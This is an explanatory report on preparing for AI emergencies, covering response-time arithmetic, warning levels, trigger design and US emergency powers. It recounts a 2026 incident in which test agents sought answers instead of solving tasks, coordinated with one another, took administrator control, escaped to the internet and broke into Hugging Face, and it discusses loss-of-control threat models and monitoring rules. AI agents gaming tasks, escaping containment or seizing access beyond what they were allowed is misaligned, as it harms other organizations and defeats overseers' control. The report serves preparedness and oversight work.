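# Pre-positioned capacity and pre-authorized emergency powers for responding to AI threats

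## Response time and what can be prepared in advance

Emergency preparedness is the work governments, companies and other organizations do before an emergency so they can act quickly once it starts. Fire departments keep engines fuelled, health ministries store vaccines, and legislatures pass laws that let officials act in a disaster without waiting for a vote. Researchers and governments now apply the same thinking to artificial intelligence (AI). An AI system might escape human control, or someone might use one in a large attack. Some of the response to either could be prepared in advance.

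Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined how well the US federal government could detect and respond to such events. They drew on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats without knowing what form they will take or when they will come. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) treats China's emergency-management system, in place since the early 2000s, as a foundation for preparing for AI emergencies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, concluded that managing a loss of control "could require substantial advance preparation", even though nobody can say how likely that is or when it would happen.

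Preparation takes two main forms. *Pre-positioned capacity* means equipment, stocks, staff or technical controls built before an emergency and kept ready for it. A *pre-authorized power* is an existing legal authority that an official can invoke without new legislation. The main argument for both is that they save time in an emergency.

### Response time and the response window

*Response time*, or R, is the time from the first detectable sign of an emergency to an effective countermeasure. It is the sum of five steps:

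R = detection + decision + authorization + mobilization + execution

Detection lasts until someone in a position to act recognizes what the sign means. During decision, the responsible people settle on a measure, and during authorization they get the legal right to carry it out. During mobilization, they assemble people, equipment and money. Execution runs from the first action until the measure works. In practice these steps overlap (an agency can load trucks while its lawyers are still reviewing the legal authority), so adding up their durations somewhat overstates R.

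The *response window*, W, is the time from the same first sign to the point after which a response can no longer succeed. A response succeeds when R is shorter than W. Both R and W start at the first detectable sign, whether or not anyone has noticed it, so slow detection leaves responders less time to act.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates loss-of-control cases in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. By this distinction, the window W ends when a case moves from the first kind to the second. Gruetzemacher argues that security engineering, such as physical power-plant shutdown switches that only people can operate, can move a case back from impossible to extremely costly. Some preparations therefore lengthen W without changing R.

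Nobody has a body of measured response times for AI emergencies, but public health has one for outbreaks. Its "7-1-7" target allows seven days from an outbreak's emergence to its detection, one day to notify the authorities, and seven more to complete a set of early response actions. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 health emergencies in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. The median time was 6 days to detect, 0 to notify and 8 to respond, and only 11 of the 41 events (27%) met all three targets. Officials chose the events rather than sampling them at random, so these figures may not describe outbreaks in general. The World Health Organization made 7-1-7 a target in its 2025 work programme, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness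 in outbreak detection and response*, a study of Thailand.

The causes of delay differed between detection and response. Of the 41 obstacles to detection that the officials named, 12 were health workers not suspecting the disease. Of the 56 obstacles to response, 9 were missing or late resources and 7 were shortages of protective equipment or countermeasures. In the median event, the first response action came on the day of notification, and the remaining actions took the rest of the eight days.

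One slow step can account for most of the total delay. Uganda's 2022 outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, emerged on 5 August and was detected and reported on 17 September, and the early response came on 26 September, according to IANPHI (2023), an association of national public health institutes. Detection took 43 days and the response took 9, so a perfect stockpile could have saved at most 9 of the 52 days.

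### Which preparation shortens which step

Warning systems shorten the time needed to detect an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warning signs by level. At level 2, worrying behaviour appears as isolated incidents in deployed systems; at level 5, control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures no longer work. A scale like this lets an analyst report those signs before the harm is obvious. At present, though, AI incidents surface mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits, according to participants at a December 2025 expert session summarized in The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026). In July 2026 OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, roamed the internet unchecked for four days, according to the office of Rep. Lieu in *AI models are escaping their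 cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). The Future Society also cautions that early detection has value only if someone can then intervene, which follows from the arithmetic of R.

Triggers and drills shorten the time it takes to decide on a response. A trigger is a condition, agreed beforehand, that starts a planned response, so officials only have to establish whether it has been met. Chatham House makes this case for "red lines" that states agree on before a crisis and pair with ready-made tools. Drills show whether the people involved know the plan and can reach one another. Wasil and colleagues recommended both triggers and drills. A year later, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, still found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response.

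Standing law shortens the time needed for authorization, sometimes to almost nothing. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. The company concluded that it could comply only by shutting them down for everyone, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until 30 June. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the government used export controls because it had no standard process for judging the risk and no proportionate remedy. The episode suggests that the government can use existing powers to act on an AI system without a new statute, but that a power Congress wrote for another purpose may fit badly.

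Stockpiles and built-in controls shorten mobilization and execution. A health ministry that already has masks in a warehouse does not have to buy them once an emergency starts, and a data center with a tested cut-off does not have to improvise one. Large AI systems run across many computers, so "there's no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026), and building a cut-off takes some engineering.

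Some built-in controls go further and act without a human decision during the crisis. Gruetzemacher calls them circuit-breakers and compares them to automatic trading halts on stock markets and the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. The designers make the decision and secure the authority when they set the threshold, perhaps years earlier. Gruetzemacher recommends them for accidents, such as automated agents competing for resources faster than people can follow. Against a system actively working to evade control, he prefers deliberate, authorized escalation, because an adversary adapts to whatever the responders do.

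### An illustrative example

Suppose an AI agent has copied itself onto rented servers at dozens of hosting companies and is using them to break into other servers. The government wants every affected server cut off from the network. The numbers are invented and only illustrate which steps of the response can take days.

| Step | Unprepared (days) | Prepared (days) | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
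| Detection | 12 | 2 | Hosting companies watch for known signs and report them to one office |
| Decision | 8 | 0.5 | A written trigger, which officials have rehearsed |
| Authorization | 20 | 0.5 | A statute already covers the order, so the legislature need not pass one |
| Mobilization | 15 | 1 | Trained staff are on call, with current contacts at each company |
| Execution | 5 | 1 | The companies have built and tested a way to isolate servers |
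| **Response time (R)** | **60** | **5** | |

Authorization accounts for 19.5 of the 55 days saved, the largest share. A government that had only the statute would still need 40.5 days to respond. One that had made every preparation except the warning system would need 15, and would be unaware of the problem for 12 of them. Getting the full saving requires all of the preparations, which is awkward because different bodies are responsible for them. Companies are responsible for the monitoring and the controls, a legislature for the statute, and an agency for the drills.

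In this example, the 55 days saved by preparation change the outcome only if the window W is between 5 and 60 days. If it is 90 days, even the unprepared government succeeds, and if it is two days, both governments fail. The value of those saved days therefore depends on how likely W is to fall in that range.

### Three threats

The first threat is *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining control is hard or impossible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this would take a system that is able to undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and is in a setting that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026 the report judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant ones. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and some consider it implausible.

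In an AI-enabled attack on infrastructure, people use AI to find weaknesses in software and write code that exploits them, with a target such as a power grid, hospital network or payment system. The report found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already used general-purpose AI in their operations. Wasil and colleagues' cyber scenario starts earlier, when a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Such a theft removes much of a government's ability to respond, because the thief can run the model anywhere.

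In an AI-assisted biological attack, someone uses AI to help make or modify a pathogen and then releases it. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. It is hard to assess how much the need for materials and laboratory skill still holds attackers back.

Most preparations for the early steps are useful against all three threats. Wasil and colleagues' list includes a hotline with staff trained to recognize AI emergencies, regular interviews with employees of AI companies, a government unit that plans and raises the alarm, and drills. None of these depends much on the type of emergency, though each type needs its own drill script. General civil resilience is also widely useful. Small Wars Journal (2026) proposes local stocks of medicine, fuel, food and water, and hospitals that can treat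 mass casualties while their computers are impaired. The proposal is meant for cyberattacks and other civil emergencies, but the same hospitals would also cope better in a pandemic, or if a government had to shut down networks to contain an AI system. Gruetzemacher also expects officials to be more willing to order a shutdown if they know the country can survive it. If he is right, the food and fuel stocks would shorten the decision step too.

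The later steps need more specialized tools. Vaccines, antiviral drugs and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA help only against the biological threat. *Shutdown capability*, the technical means to slow, suspend or stop an AI system, helps against loss of control and against attackers who depend on a model hosted by a company. It does not help against a virus that is already spreading, and it helps little against a model whose weights are public, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Equipment for restarting a power grid helps mainly against the infrastructure threat, but it would also be useful in a loss of control if a government had cut the power on purpose.

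### Takeoff speed and the uncertain window

The three threats probably have very different windows. A pathogen has to spread from person to person, and health agencies have long experience of how fast that happens. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* contrasts industrial accidents, which unfold over hours or days, with AI failures that could spread across connected networks in minutes. Jackson (2026) supports this concern in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, he notes that systems with tightly linked parts leave little time to notice and correct an error, and that companies are adding fast-acting AI agents to such systems. If W is only minutes, only an automatic control can act in time.

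*Takeoff speed*, meaning how quickly AI would go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, is also uncertain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites three ranges that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2014: decades to centuries for a slow takeoff, months to years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a similar transition would take 1.5 years if development runs at full speed. That transition starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

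The main argument for a fast takeoff is that AI systems could do the research that produces better AI systems, creating a feedback loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) holds that this loop could compress years of progress into months or less through better software alone. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) counters that great intelligence speeds up discovery only where there are many uncertain hypotheses to sort through, and that testing them in the physical world still requires experiments, which take time. In its model, superintelligence gains a factor of only 1.8 when the remaining tasks are easy. This objection is strong for scenarios in which an AI must invent new physical technology, but much weaker for a loop that runs in software or a system that needs only to break into computers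 and copy itself.

Takeoff speed describes progress over a whole period and W describes a single emergency, but they are connected in at least two ways. First, a more capable system can gain money, computers and helpers sooner after it escapes, and Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if it gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Second, the acceleration could happen inside AI laboratories before the wider economy shows signs of it. A government that planned its drills and set its triggers for the systems it knows about might then face a much stronger one. Because forecasts of takeoff range from days to decades, nobody can assign W a single number.

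### What preparation costs

The most obvious cost is upkeep, since warehouses, trained staff and standby generators need funding every year, even though most years have no emergency. This spending does not guarantee that the capacity will work. *Readiness decay* is the unnoticed decline in the chance that a standby capacity or plan will work when needed. Drugs expire, phone numbers change, and engineers replace the system that a shutdown procedure was written for. In the example, an outdated contact list could lengthen mobilization from one day back towards 15 days, and the government might find out only during the emergency.

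The risk of abuse is harder to estimate. Officials can use an emergency power for purposes unrelated to the emergency. They can also act in good faith but use an emergency measure when no emergency justifies it, which is called *false activation*. These risks grow out of the time savings themselves. The unprepared government spent 20 days on authorization, and on some of those days a legislator, a judge or a company's lawyer could have objected. The standing statute cuts authorization to half a day.

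## Detecting an AI emergency and deciding to act

Emergency stocks and standing laws save time only after somebody has noticed the emergency and decided to respond. In the invented example above, those two steps took 20 of the unprepared government's 60 days. A real case from July 2026, in which OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, suggests that they can take weeks even in favourable conditions. OpenAI owned the models, ran the test environment and needed nobody's permission to stop the tests. Yet the tests continued for 23 days after a security alert first pointed to them, apart from a pause of about two days.

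### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using a test named ExploitGym to measure how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. OpenAI kept them in a closed environment and switched off some safeguards so that the scores would show their full ability. Some agents looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks, inferred that Hugging Face might have them, and broke into its systems. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

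| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They take it offline and begin repairs |
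| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, having detected and contained the intrusion earlier that week, discloses it. It has also told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
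| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about unusual activity in the company's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and blocks ExploitGym from running |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Fortune (2026), using a later timeline from Hugging Face, dates the attack to 9–13 July, which fits the four days that Rep. Lieu's office counted.

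On 27 June an alert came within a day of the agents first gaining administrator access. The responders correctly identified which test was behind it, but did not make the right decision about what to do. On 5 July they found a much more serious problem, but treated it mainly as a fault in one piece of software. They repaired the fault, reported it to the software's maker the next day and restarted the tests the day after. The leaders of the incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating with one another, or why that mattered. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

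OpenAI had to act by 11 July to protect Hugging Face, but it acted on 20 July. If the 27 June alert counts as the first detectable sign, the response window W was 14 days and the response time R was 23 days. If the sighting in May was the first sign, W was 46 days and R was 55 days. Either way, the response came nine days too late. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI would presumably have resumed testing at some point, and agents in later runs got out through a different flaw after the July repair.

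Agents triggered the 19 July alert by attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, in activity that OpenAI describes as separate from the Hugging Face compromise. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, and the two companies realized that they were probably investigating the same incident. Four days earlier, Hugging Face had announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it did not know which model was responsible.

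Hugging Face was quicker, partly because it used AI to sort through its security data. Its staff then had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried commercial models, but the safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and vet such a model before an incident. Doing so is a cheap way to pre-position capacity, and it shortens the time between detecting a problem and understanding it. The intruder had spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

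### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the incident, OpenAI extended its use of software that checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to get around security. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page, and tools to halt one type of test across the company.

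The main change is that tests now stop unless staff can show that the alert was false, whereas on 27 June they continued because staff saw no need to stop them. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on what counts as a false alert. The activity in June was real, so a strict reading would have required a pause, but staff might have reasoned that a hacking test naturally produces hacking and let the run continue. OpenAI says it is drawing up a list of behaviours that require escalation, graded by severity, and deciding who may order a pause. Those definitions will probably matter more than the number of minutes.

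The events of 19 July give some idea of what the rule could prevent. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 agents were reading 956 of the company's stored passwords and keys, and by 16:48 one had created an administrator account. Staff began removing the agents' footholds early the next day. A pause within an hour of the alert would have come before these events.

OpenAI also says that if the new monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the company's security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents had been on the internet for three days by then. But OpenAI improved the system after studying this incident, so detecting the same incident is a fairly easy test. Staff must also decide how to respond to a page, and in June those who received an alert chose to let the run continue.

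### Warning levels

OpenAI's rule covers one company's experiments, but a government has to judge many different kinds of reports from many companies. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology published a warning scale meant to put these reports in order. It borrows from the United Kingdom's terrorism threat levels and the US military's DEFCON scale. Analysts watch for seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorized acquisition of resources, pursuit of goals the designers did not intend, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. They then place the situation at one of five levels above a baseline.

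| Level | What puts the situation there |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicators in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1, low | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | A consistent pattern across different uses, two or more indicators in the same system, or behaviour that is becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
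| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that act outside their intended limits and undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections do not work and harm is occurring at scale, or a system has pursued its own aims with cascading effects on other systems |

The first steps up the scale depend on where the behaviour appears and how often. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), one of the scale's designers explains that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends instead on whether people can still reverse the situation. They can at level 3, but by level 4 they may be starting to lose that ability, and the system may already be working against its safeguards. A government that wants to act while W is still open should therefore plan to act at level 3. The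 designers add that by level 4 such systems may already be in use at scale, and that at the highest levels events may move too fast for people to contain them.

The July incident is hard to place on the scale. The models were in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but they also acted outside their intended limits, defeated the controls around them and harmed another company, all of which belong to level 4. The scale's designers seem to have assumed that research settings are contained and that danger grows as a model moves into ordinary use. But an AI company's most capable model may be one it has not released, as was the case here. Because two competent analysts could rate the same event three levels apart, the scale will not save officials much time.

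The Institute takes no position on which level the world has reached. It also leaves concrete mitigation measures to later publications, so the levels are not yet full triggers, which would each have a planned response.

### What governments can see

The hotline and the employee interviews that Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024 would give the US government its own sources of warning. In 2025, Somani and colleagues, writing for the research institute RAND, found that governments and companies still had no common framework for loss of control and did not agree on which AI abilities could lead to it, how safeguards would interact with those abilities, or which warning signs were best.

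Detection still relied on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with limited checking by outsiders. A model may behave differently in a test than in use, and once its weights are public, people can modify and run it unmonitored. Somani and colleagues recommended shared criteria for detection, tracking of the computing power that AI developers use, and protected channels through which employees can report concerns. They also asked governments to consider mandatory incident reporting, and developers to write escalation procedures and practise them regularly.

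Mandatory reporting looks more useful after July. OpenAI's first public account, OpenAI (2026), appeared only a day after the company linked its models to the break-in, but neither it nor the updates that followed that month mentioned the alert of 27 June. The public learned of the alert in late August, two months later. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments in European crisis exercises also had to rely on whatever the developer chose to share. It suggests using public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information. It also reports that international negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis.

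### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND has used simulations to try to find out how officials would decide. Its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at every intellectual task. In the center's Day After AGI series, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the senior US officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The group receives a briefing on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discusses what to recommend, and then receives a second briefing in which the crisis has usually worsened. Participants need no preparation, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many groups.

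*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario about an AI-driven cyberattack, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. The 50 participants were 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Analysts made up most of the first three groups, and the fourth consisted entirely of officials.

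In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, with similar attacks reported around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

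Working out who was responsible delayed the participants most. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to mobilize against further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If the cause was a rogue AI, they wanted China's prompt help in locking down networks. The government could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help. The participants came up with three steps that would make sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

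The second obstacle was a shortage of options. In every run, participants wanted to shut down the systems most at risk, but they did not know which systems those were, whether the government could shut them down, or how doing so would affect the economy. They had no list of vulnerable infrastructure, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's broad sectors instead. Many noted that most of the people able to analyse a rogue model work for private companies. In one run, participants pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks they needed to coordinate a response. They concluded that the United States had neither thought through a plan nor built the capabilities to carry one out.

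These exercises are better evidence of what officials would ask for than of how long they would take. The organizers fixed the length of the discussion, and the scenario settled attribution after a week. RAND also chose an extreme case, and its analysts decided which parts of the discussion counted as key issues. Still, the July incident supports the central finding. Attribution took at least four days even though the two companies involved were willing to cooperate, and it depended on one of them finding the other's credentials in its own investigation. A hostile state or an AI that hid evidence of its actions would presumably take longer to identify.

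RAND's other scenarios point to different bottlenecks. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, ran ten exercises with 119 participants on the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. Participants ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the top need, above any means of response. In an exercise on an AGI race, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that participants' advice depended on how much time they believed they had, and that moving faster meant cutting short normal government processes. Officials who misjudge W may therefore choose the wrong measure as well as act at the wrong time.

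### How sensitive a trigger should be

A trigger agreed in advance would have spared these participants some of their debate, but somebody has to decide how much evidence should set it off. Requiring too little will cause many false activations, and requiring too much will mean the response comes late or not at all.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an office receives 1,005 reports of suspicious AI behaviour a year, of which five are real emergencies and the rest are harmless. The office can choose a strict trigger, a sensitive one, or a sensitive one followed by a 30-minute check in which staff try to rule out a false alarm.

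| | Strict | Sensitive | Sensitive, with a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real emergencies caught, out of 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| False activations, out of 1,000 | 5 | 100 | 20 |
| Share of activations that are real | 38% | 5% | 20% |

Real emergencies are so rare that 95% of the sensitive trigger's activations are false, even though it goes off for only one harmless report in ten. Compared with the strict trigger, it catches two more emergencies a year but produces 95 more false activations. That is worthwhile if missing an emergency does more than 47.5 times as much harm as a false activation.

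Whether a sensitive or a strict trigger is better depends on the response it triggers. Suppose the response is to pause one company's test. A false alarm would waste $20,000 of work and a missed emergency would cost $10 million, which is 500 times as much, so the sensitive trigger is clearly better. Now suppose the response is to cut off a whole region's data centers. A false alarm would cost $500 million and a missed emergency would cost $10 billion, which is only 20 times as much, so the strict trigger is better, even though the emergencies it misses are far larger.

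The check changes the second result because it leaves the sensitive trigger with only 15 more false activations than the strict one. The sensitive trigger then becomes worthwhile at a ratio of 7.5, which even the regional cut-off meets. This is the best argument for a rule like OpenAI's, but it assumes that the emergency can wait half an hour and that the staff never dismiss a real one. If they dismissed two of the five real emergencies, the office would catch three, the same as with the strict trigger, but would have 20 false activations instead of five.

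Staff are more likely to make that mistake when most alarms are false, because people who have seen 100 false alarms in a year will probably expect the next one to be false too. If they ignored half of all activations from the sensitive trigger, it would catch an average of 2.5 real emergencies a year, fewer than the strict one would. A government can reduce the problem by giving each measure its own trigger. It could pause a single test or isolate one data center on fairly weak evidence, then use the time to look for the stronger evidence that a regional cut-off should require.

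## Emergency powers already in American and British law

Officials who decide to cut off a data center still need legal authority to order it. In the invented example above, getting that authority took 20 days without a suitable statute and half a day with one. The United States and Britain both have emergency laws that a leader could invoke within hours, but legislators wrote them for wars, shortages, sanctions and disasters. American law spreads these powers across several statutes, each with its own trigger and kind of order. Britain has a single, very broad power, which lapses within days unless Parliament approves its use.

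### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, to let the President direct industry towards military needs. Presidents have since delegated most of its powers to government departments. The Act's definition of "national defense", quoted by the Mercatus Center, includes homeland security, energy production, stockpiling and emergency preparedness. An AI-driven attack on the power grid would probably fall under this definition, and a model that had escaped onto commercial servers might too.

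Title I lets the President require a company to accept a government order and fill it before any other customer's if he considers this necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. Under Commerce Department regulations, companies usually have 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject such an order. For emergency preparedness orders, the government can require an answer within 12 hours if a hazard is imminent, or within six if it has already occurred. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. In an AI emergency, officials could speed up mobilization by using priority orders to get computing time, replacement equipment or a security firm's services ahead of commercial customers.

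Title I also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities, deciding who may have them and for what purpose. Before he can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without disrupting the market enough to cause appreciable hardship.

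A House bill, H.R. 7688, would narrow Title I. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a president could use the priority powers only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but by August nobody had introduced a Senate version.

Title III lets the government finance production through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies, generally after a formal finding that the product is essential to national defence. In October 2026 President Trump made such a finding about energy shortfalls, as Jeyaretnam (2026) reported in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*. The same month, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced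 up to $150 million for refineries. Such funding arrives too late for an emergency already under way, but it could pay for preparations. Title III also allows the government to install its own equipment in private industrial facilities. If data centers count as industrial facilities, Title III could fund tested cut-offs there. But purchases and subsidies of more than $50 million for a single shortfall normally need an act of Congress.

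Title VII lets the President demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony when needed to administer the Act or study the country's industrial base. President Biden relied on this power in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The companies had to describe their training runs, their protection of model weights and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

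The revocation did not change the Act, so a later president could require the reports again without new legislation. Officials could learn from them which companies run the largest models and clusters, and whom to call. The reports would not help much in finding an escaped copy of a model, since a quarterly report could be three months old.

Title VII also protects companies from antitrust suits when they make joint emergency plans under government supervision, and it lets the government keep a volunteer reserve of industry executives. Both provisions could bring AI companies' experts into a response, but only if the government organizes the plans and the reserve beforehand.

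### Expiry dates and the 2025 lapse

The Defense Production Act was in force in early December 2026, but most of its powers were due to expire on 11 December. A stopgap law, reprinted in the Congressional Record (2026), had extended them from 30 September. Government funding was due to run out on the same day as the powers. In late November, Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that lawmakers expected another stopgap lasting until February or March. That law would need its own clause to extend the Act's expiring powers.

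Most of the Defense Production Act's powers last lapsed on 30 September 2025. They returned on 12 November, when the President signed a continuing appropriations law (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)*, 2025). Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts one other lapse in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991. A few provisions, including those on joint emergency plans and protection from liability, never expire (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025).

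The government would therefore have lacked its main power to compel companies in an AI emergency in October 2025. The lapse attracted little notice, less than the end of two small-business research programmes, according to the lawyers Ramish, Prince and Amorosi (2025) in *Defense Production Act Lapse*. A response plan written that summer around priority orders would have stopped working when the power expired, and its owners might easily have missed this even though the expiry date was public.

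### The Anthropic dispute and the power to order a stop

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until Friday 27 February to allow unrestricted military use of its AI. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), which cites people familiar with the meeting. Lawfare and the Associated Press also reported the threat. That Friday, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the other penalty he had threatened, according to the anonymous *Legal Analysis of the February 27, 2026 Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026).

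Some experts told Grantham-Philips that using the Act this way would be unprecedented (*What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*). According to Lawfare's analysis, whether it would be legal depends on exactly what the government demands. An order for the model Anthropic already sells, but on different terms, resembles an ordinary priority order. An order to retrain the model without its restrictions is harder to defend, because the Commerce Department's regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply.

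In that dispute the government wanted more use of a model. In a loss of control it would want less, and it is doubtful that the Act is suited to that. The best argument that it is suited relies on the power of allocation. Title I covers services and facilities as well as goods, and a company that rents out servers provides both services and facilities. Under the regulations, an allocation order can require a company to refrain from an activity, such as producing an item. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in April 2020 to stop companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also describes the Act as a broad tool for mobilization that could apply substantially to AI.

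But the export order reserved scarce masks for Americans who needed them. An order to switch off a rogue model would not allocate anything scarce, so a court might see it as safety regulation that Congress never approved. Officials could instead try placing a priority order for all of a data center's computing capacity, which would displace every other workload, including the rogue model. That order would be a pretext unless the government really needed the computers, perhaps to analyse the attack. Officials also cannot use the Act to take over the building, because Congress let the Act's original power to requisition property lapse on 30 June 1953, according to testimony by the Congressional Research Service (2024).

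The Act therefore gives the government a weak case against a company that objects to stopping. It is more useful when a company is willing to stop but fears lawsuits from its customers. Section 707 shields anyone who complies with an order under the Act from liability for damages, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The company could shut down at once and leave any dispute over the order's validity for later.

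### Economic, communications and grid powers

Many other American powers become available only when the President declares a national emergency. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure but does not define an emergency, so the President decides what counts as one. He must name the statutes he intends to use, notify Congress and publish the declaration, which can take effect the same day. It lasts a year, and he can renew it. Congress can end it by joint resolution, but he can veto the resolution, so opponents usually need two-thirds of both houses. Any power to give companies orders comes from the statutes he names, not from the declaration itself.

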